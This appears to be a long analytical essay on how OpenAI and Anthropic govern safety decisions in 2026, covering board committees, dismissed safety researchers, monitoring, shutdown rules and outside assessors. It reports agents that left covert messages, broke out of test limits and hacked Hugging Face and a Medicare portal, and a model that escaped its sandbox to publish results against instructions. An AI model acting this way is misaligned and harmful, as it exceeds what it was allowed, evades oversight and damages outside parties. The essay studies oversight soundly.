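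The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, at most nine weeks after the cancellation. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. Nine weeks may be long enough to correct a fault in a model's later training, but it is also long enough to train a model just to pass the tests its predecessor failed. The best evidence of which happened would be an outside body's results for both versions. The committee could have asked for that comparison before the release, but whether it did is, again, apparently not public.

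Jackson's main objection is that OpenAI should not be making these decisions at all. A company has a financial interest in offering the best model on the market, and its competitors may be less careful when they face the same decisions. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough. That would remove the conflict of interest, but a government would need staff who could run such tests at the industry's pace, and it would have political interests of its own. The British institute was evidently able to find problems relevant to Astra's release, but it had no power to delay the release while it looked for them.

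### How independent the committee is

The committee sits within the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. Under the memorandum, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of that company. On paper, then, Altman can't dismiss the committee members who oversee his releases. They can also help remove the board he reports to.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they check the safety of plans they approved themselves. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, but the memorandum lets him observe all the commercial board's meetings and see the information it gets about safety decisions. In September 2026 the foundation added a second director who sits only on its board, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He can also observe the commercial board but not vote on it. If the other three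 members have stayed, two of the five now have no vote on the company's business.

The overlap's one advantage is that directors with both roles hear about a planned product early. Observer seats for Kolter and Christiano should provide most of that benefit without the conflict.

Even directors who sit only on the foundation's board have a financial conflict, because the foundation owns 26% of the company. If halting a release cut the company's value by a hypothetical $10 billion, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have given to good causes. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it's "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires safety decisions to come before financial considerations, which gives a director a good argument for a halt but can't remove the financial incentive against one.

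The committee's budget for staff also matters. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Without staff, its members must judge a model from summaries written by the people who built and tested it. The West Midlands committee was in the same position because it worked from briefing papers.

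Christiano (2026) explained why he joined in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI systems could soon take over AI research, after which progress might become extremely fast. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If both happen together, people could permanently lose control of AI. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

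Christiano does not believe the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". His appointment makes it harder to argue that the committee consists of people who think everything is fine. It also gives the committee another member who can read a technical report critically. Kolter had presumably been doing this alone.

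Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee doesn't meet that standard. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. There are good reasons to keep the discussions private, since they cover security weaknesses and unreleased products. But the committee could publish a single line after each major release, recording whether it had reviewed the model, asked for changes or ordered a delay. Meta's Oversight Board and the West Midlands committee publish far more.

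### What the committee hears from staff

In December 2023 OpenAI promised that the new Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, as ETV Bharat reported. The 2025 framework does not repeat this promise. Under the framework, the group sends its recommendations to leadership. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require information, but it has to know that a report exists before it can ask for it.

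The committee is supposed to have other sources of information. In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through an internal procedure. Three events in the second half of 2026 raised doubts about how well information from staff was being passed on.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and called this streamlining before a public share sale. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and then added OpenAI's response. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw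 its story.

Much of this dispute is about the word "disbanded". Both sides agree that senior people in charge of separate subjects now share the work. Constantin was concerned that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more, which matters because some risks span several subjects. The framework gives the example of a model that is skilled at hacking and can also act alone for long periods, which might let it get around OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has this overview. If so, much of what the Safety Advisory Group and the committee learn about severe risks depends on one manager.

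Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Outsiders read the safety reports to learn how OpenAI tested a model, so Robinson would have had an unusually good view of any gap between the tests and the published account. One person's opinion of a culture is hard to check, but the committee could have asked him for details.

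The most serious case came later that month, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones first and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI's stated reason is that they broke company rules on sensitive information, and it denies dismissing them over safety concerns they had raised. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders.

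A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during the investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. By their account, the company was still writing its rules for such work during the investigation, and Korbak had tried to follow them.

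Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He had discussed the commitment with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang still had access to an executive's email from recruiting work because the IT department had not removed it when asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story to the press about new, less readable model designs.

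Outsiders can't settle who is right, and disappearing messages leave little evidence for either side. Both sides may be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that was unclear or new, and OpenAI may have applied it more strictly than before. A company with dangerous technology needs rules about what its staff tell outsiders. But the letter's main complaint would stand even if the dismissals were justified. The letter argues that if staff can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed, and cautious people will keep quiet.

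The letter contains three requests to OpenAI. The first is to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The second is not to pursue developments that make models' reasoning harder to monitor. The third is to publicly support open discussion of safety, with clear rules for working with outside groups. Writing down those rules would be the easiest of these steps, and would also help OpenAI defend any future dismissal.

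On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also asked for answers by 13 November to 11 groups of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired others for similar reasons. As members of the minority party, they couldn't force OpenAI to answer.

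Their letter also cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's article doesn't mention whether anyone passed the warning to the committee. If the warning stopped with the executives, the people who could halt a release did not know they had a reason to do so.

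The committee can find this out without Congress. It can require information from leadership, so it could ask for the evidence behind the dismissals and for every safety warning that executives rejected in the past year. It could also interview the three researchers, who no longer depend on OpenAI for their jobs.

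## How OpenAI handled incidents with its own agents in 2026

A model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. While OpenAI was training and testing its agents in June and July 2026, they broke into an Australian government website and the AI platform Hugging Face. The staff on call were the first people who had to decide whether to stop the agents.

### How staff handled three alerts

Before the breach at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes how staff handled the warnings.

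In late May, one team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it should have had no access. On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found that agents were using a store of software packages as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice in its account, but a network scan may have looked like normal behaviour for a model in a hacking test.

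The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the package store. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store, so the responders took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it again eight days earlier, but this information had not reached the people who decided when the tests could restart.

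Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The third alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems and gained control of a research cluster. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

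### What happens to an alert now

After the breach, OpenAI extended automated monitoring to far more of its training and testing. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause also applies to training runs.

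Under the new rule, a real alert of the highest severity leads to a pause. On 27 June, responders established that the alert was real but let the test continue. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

Even these limits may be too long. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents made a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data for the first time. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted live credentials on their message board. OpenAI allows more time than that for sending the first notification.

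OpenAI has not published a complete scale of severity levels. In August it was still developing one, with triggers such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attacks on another company's security. For training runs it planned three responses, in decreasing order of urgency: containing the model immediately, correcting it during the run, or correcting it before the next run. Without the complete scale, outsiders can't tell whether a network scan like the one on 27 June would now be severe enough for anyone to be paged.

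It is also unclear who may restart the work. In its plan, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides on pauses, containment and "approving restoration", but it named no one. This gap mattered on 7 July, when the tests resumed two days after responders found that agents controlled the package store. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the board committee must approve a restart after a severe alert.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of these alerts need human review, how many are false, or how long people take to answer them. The 30-minute limits are targets, and the clearest public evidence of an actual response time is the five and a half hours on 19 July, before the new rules.

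The number of alerts matters because of the pause rule. If each severe alert took the full 30 minutes to check, one reviewer working around the clock could check 48 a day. With more than that, staff would have to pause work because nobody had time to read the alerts. The company could hire more reviewers, but raising the threshold for severe alerts would be cheaper.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

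OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. In June, an agent researching medical spending had tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

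Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

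Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late notice, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
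| OpenAI's staff notice | Warning signs from late May; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI's leaders act | Tests stopped from 19 July; no public date for executives' first decision | No public date |
| OpenAI tells the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September from the prime minister |

Counted in Australian dates, 97 days passed between the Medicare breach and its public disclosure. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach for up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 more before telling Australia. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later and became public five days after that.

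The 54-day delay was a failure of detection, but OpenAI largely chose the 29-day delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The flaw was still there in September, and Services Australia could not fix it before learning of it. Otherwise, waiting for a full account might have been reasonable.

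The email's wording may have slowed the response further. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, which sounds like a routine tip-off, and the agency first checked that the flaw existed. A phone call to Australia's national cybersecurity agency saying that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government server would probably have led to faster action.

The same blog cites a *Guardian* report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It isn't public whether Altman knew about it. Either news of a break-in at a foreign government had not reached the chief executive weeks after his security team documented it, or he knew and missed a much faster way to tell the Australian government.

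The delay shows that OpenAI's escalation rules were much weaker for cases that had to be reported outside the company. Staff had pagers and a time limit for severe alerts, but OpenAI notified the Australian government by emailing a public inbox. OpenAI had also needed to ask for a police contact after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Its August plan mentioned telling affected parties "where appropriate" but set no deadline. OpenAI published that plan two weeks after documenting the Medicare breach and two weeks before telling Australia.

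OpenAI told Hugging Face much sooner, about a day after the third alert. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. The Medicare case is better evidence of how quickly the company reports an incident that nobody else has discovered.

### Withdrawing a model, pausing training and automating shutdown

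OpenAI withdrew a different model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, from use by its own staff before the problems became as serious. During limited internal use, staff told the model to post the results of one task only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then also published the results on a public code-sharing site.

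OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It trained the model to remember instructions better and added monitoring that can pause a session and notify the user. It then restored access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the missed actions to be low in severity.

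The session pause is the closest thing to an automatic pause that OpenAI has described, and it stops one session rather than the whole model. OpenAI gave more detail about why it restored this model than Michigan Medicine did for its sepsis alerts, but it apparently did not say who approved the restoration.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing the details. He objected to bringing it back because the new safeguards mostly caught bad actions without removing the model's tendency to attempt them. This is a fair objection to relying on monitoring indefinitely, but restoring access may be reasonable for a model that is used inside the company and closely monitored, if someone has the authority to withdraw access again quickly.

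After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had moved staff to security and alignment work, with significant costs and delays to its research.

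Shutting down the research model behind the breach took longer than stopping the tests. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models had stopped. Two days later, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed, which shows that suspending a model depends on knowing which versions are running.

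In a letter to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui on 2 September, OpenAI said it was developing tools to find and halt tests across the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). It also wants tests to stop automatically if staff don't answer a page within a short time, and eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems. OpenAI did not give the representatives the logs from the Hugging Face incident.

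The argument for automating shutdowns is speed, since the agents needed only 26 minutes to steal and share credentials. A false alarm would waste some computing time and delay researchers, but staff can usually resume a training run from a saved version, whereas they can't undo the theft of private data. People would still have to choose the threshold for a shutdown and decide when to restart, so the oversight body would need to shift its attention to those decisions.

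### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, two months after Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the agreements' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
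| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Free to set its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. METR will be able to sample the monitoring records for the training run, so it could report how often alerts occurred and how staff responded.

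Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on how such an arrangement works. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. The staff can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and many records from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

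If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee if necessary. This gives the committee a source of information outside management. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for the committee to rule on a dispute, which could be a problem in a six-week project.

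Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the removals seriously affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about internal-only models, even though one did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The committee will receive the full findings.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

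These terms are better than some earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face incident, it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The 91-page report by METR and Redwood focused on the agents' behaviour. All three security alerts fell outside those dates, so the main public account of how staff responded to them comes from OpenAI.

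The new arrangements may leave a similar gap. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If Apollo is contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. This gives employees who want to criticise a manager good reason not to contact Apollo.

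OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. The restrictions matter more for investigating a human decision than for testing a model. An assessor trying to find out why staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June would want to read their messages from that day and speak to them privately.

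### Whether disclosure shows the system working

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and published a 37-page account that included embarrassing details about its own staff. In its technical report, OpenAI said early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. It went further in a blog post the same day, saying they "should have".

Some employees argued that withdrawing the other internal model was a good sign. One, who writes as roon, pointed out that OpenAI had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its work. Dean Ball, another employee, argued for careful measurement and openness rather than alarm or complacency. Openness may also encourage other companies to disclose their incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked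 real systems during testing.

The argument is strongest for the model that OpenAI withdrew, because the company noticed the behaviour itself, stopped using the model and explained what it had changed. It is weaker for the Hugging Face breach, where Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, and weaker still for the Medicare breach. OpenAI's disclosures about both breaches mainly show that it can investigate a failure after the fact.

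Legislators objected that OpenAI controlled too much of the investigation. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit and that the incident was broader than the company had acknowledged (Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). He wants independent audits to be mandatory, so that a developer could not choose which week the auditors examine.

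In July, OpenAI said the board's committee was overseeing its review (Fortune, 2026). But Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, reported early signs that the nonprofit was not exercising the oversight those agreements were meant to ensure. It also warned that the nonprofit might lack the staff and access for that oversight, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

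*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain serious events, including loss of control, but only if these occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill.

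## Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks of the company's Claude models are acceptable. An outside trust can replace most of the company's directors, but Anthropic needs the trust's approval of a risk assessment only in one special case. At Google DeepMind, councils led by executives make the decisions about acceptable risk.

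### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report on its released models and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff specialists write the draft, and colleagues check it for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to Amodei and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards, they "promptly" share the decision, the report and the criticism with the board and the trust.

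The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* illustrates what the two approve. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, presents an eight-step argument that the danger is low or likely to be contained. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

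Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new risk report for every release, but if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis with the release. For a model that only staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so staff could use the model for a month or more before outsiders can read about those risks.

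The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, checks large contracts against it, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports of breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If Kaplan still holds it, both people who approve a risk report are founders of the company. The policy has no rule on who can dismiss the officer or what happens if the officer and Amodei disagree.

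The special case arises when Anthropic concludes that the industry's models, including its own, pose a high risk, but wants to continue because its rivals' models are just as dangerous and its own would add little risk. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. A second check is useful here because any company in a race can make the same argument. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a "major" role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the officer.

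### Outside review

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on continued work with companies like it.

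A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models meet this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, and the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

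In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended share prospectus of 10 November, which based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the duty to get an outside review depends on a model crossing the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that it does not yet apply.

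The company has sought reviews anyway. METR, one of the groups now working inside OpenAI, examined the August report's section on automated research, with access to extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

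METR published the review on 5 November, more than sixteen weeks after the date of the models it assessed. The policy sets a faster timetable, but the outside review still comes after the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. A reviewer who found a serious mistake could therefore publish it as late as 37 days after the board and trust received the report, when the model might already have been on sale for a month. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's and the trust's.

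### How staff report a breach

Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This was awkward because the officer also approves the decisions staff might report. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director.

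Anthropic promises to investigate every report and protect whoever made it from retaliation. The board receives a summary every quarter and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. An outside firm checks once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

According to AIWI, which analysed an earlier text of the reporting rules, the channel covers only suspected breaches of this policy. Other misconduct falls under separate rules that Anthropic had not published. An employee who thinks a release is reckless but within the policy has no breach to report. Anthropic does share the full risk report with 200 or more staff and a lightly edited version with nearly all other staff, so that employee can at least read the evidence.

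### What Anthropic no longer promises

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that pausing alone would not make the world safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

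This argument has some merit, but a company can use it to justify doing almost anything its rivals do. The rewrite keeps a narrower commitment to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. American developers are only a few months apart, so the condition about competitors may never be met.

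The April revision gave the trust new power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers, and required regular briefings for it (Anthropic, 2026). All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive the unedited risk report, but under the July revision Anthropic guarantees it to only 200 people. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some details, which is reasonable, and 200 readers are still far more than most oversight bodies have.

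The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which can't veto them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust owns a special class of Anthropic stock that has no economic value but carries the right to elect directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees. In October 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a Washington security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

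Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity in the company.

The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post written before the company listed its shares, describes who held the seats at the time. Ordinary shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

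The empty seat left the board with six directors, so the trust's three could not outvote the other three. Under the company's certificate, Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to a majority, but by early October it had gone about five months without naming a replacement.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The listing raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Stokel-Walker reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The founders can therefore outvote the new shareholders on these matters, but they can't vote out the trust's four directors.

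Anthropic's listing added a duty to inform investors. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties that do not apply to a voluntary safety policy.

### From a seat on the board to a release

Under Anthropic's safety policy, Amodei and the officer decide whether a particular model goes on sale. This power is separate from electing a majority of the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who follows Anthropic's governance, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit rule sending such decisions to the board.

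Suppose the two approve a model on Monday and plan to release it on Thursday. They tell the trust on Tuesday, and the trustees are alarmed. The trust can ask for an outside review, but the policy doesn't require the release to wait for one. It can withhold approval only if the case for release relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Otherwise it has to work through the directors, who could dismiss Amodei or order him to wait. If they refused, the trust would have to replace them and have the new directors take up the matter before Thursday.

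The trust's power to remove directors suits a slow disagreement about the company's direction better than a dispute over one launch. The trust can still influence a launch, but this depends on directors listening to it because it can remove them, and on Amodei not wanting a public fight.

The trust may also have powers that outsiders can't see. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to loops, the company must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice would give the trust time to act before a transfer, but the safety policy doesn't guarantee it time to act before a release.

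### The dispute over the trust's independence

The case for the independence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is that its trustees own no shares in the company, so they lose no money if a model is delayed, and that they choose new trustees themselves. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, owns 26% of the company it oversees.

Sceptics of the trust point out that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and that each later group has chosen the next. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. One-year terms also let trustees quietly drop a colleague who causes trouble.

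A more specific worry is that a trustee might hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company beforehand. But a trustee who might want an executive post has a financial interest that a ban on owning shares doesn't remove. A two-year waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would deal with this, with little downside.

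The unpublished trust agreement is the more serious problem. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish how large. If the founders' votes count in full towards that supermajority, it cannot be reached without them, since everyone else together has only 49.9%. The founders could then protect the trust against impatient investors or join with large investors to weaken it. The post by loops mentions a separate voting agreement, also unpublished, which might limit whom the trust can appoint.

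It is hard to think of a good reason to keep the rules for abolishing a safety body private, though companies do have good reasons to withhold some contracts. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot tell how secure the trustees are when they oppose the founders.

The trust has made few public statements of its own. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary by the trust. There is no public record of how often the trust has disagreed with management, or of any release it has delayed.

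### The decisions of 30 November 2026

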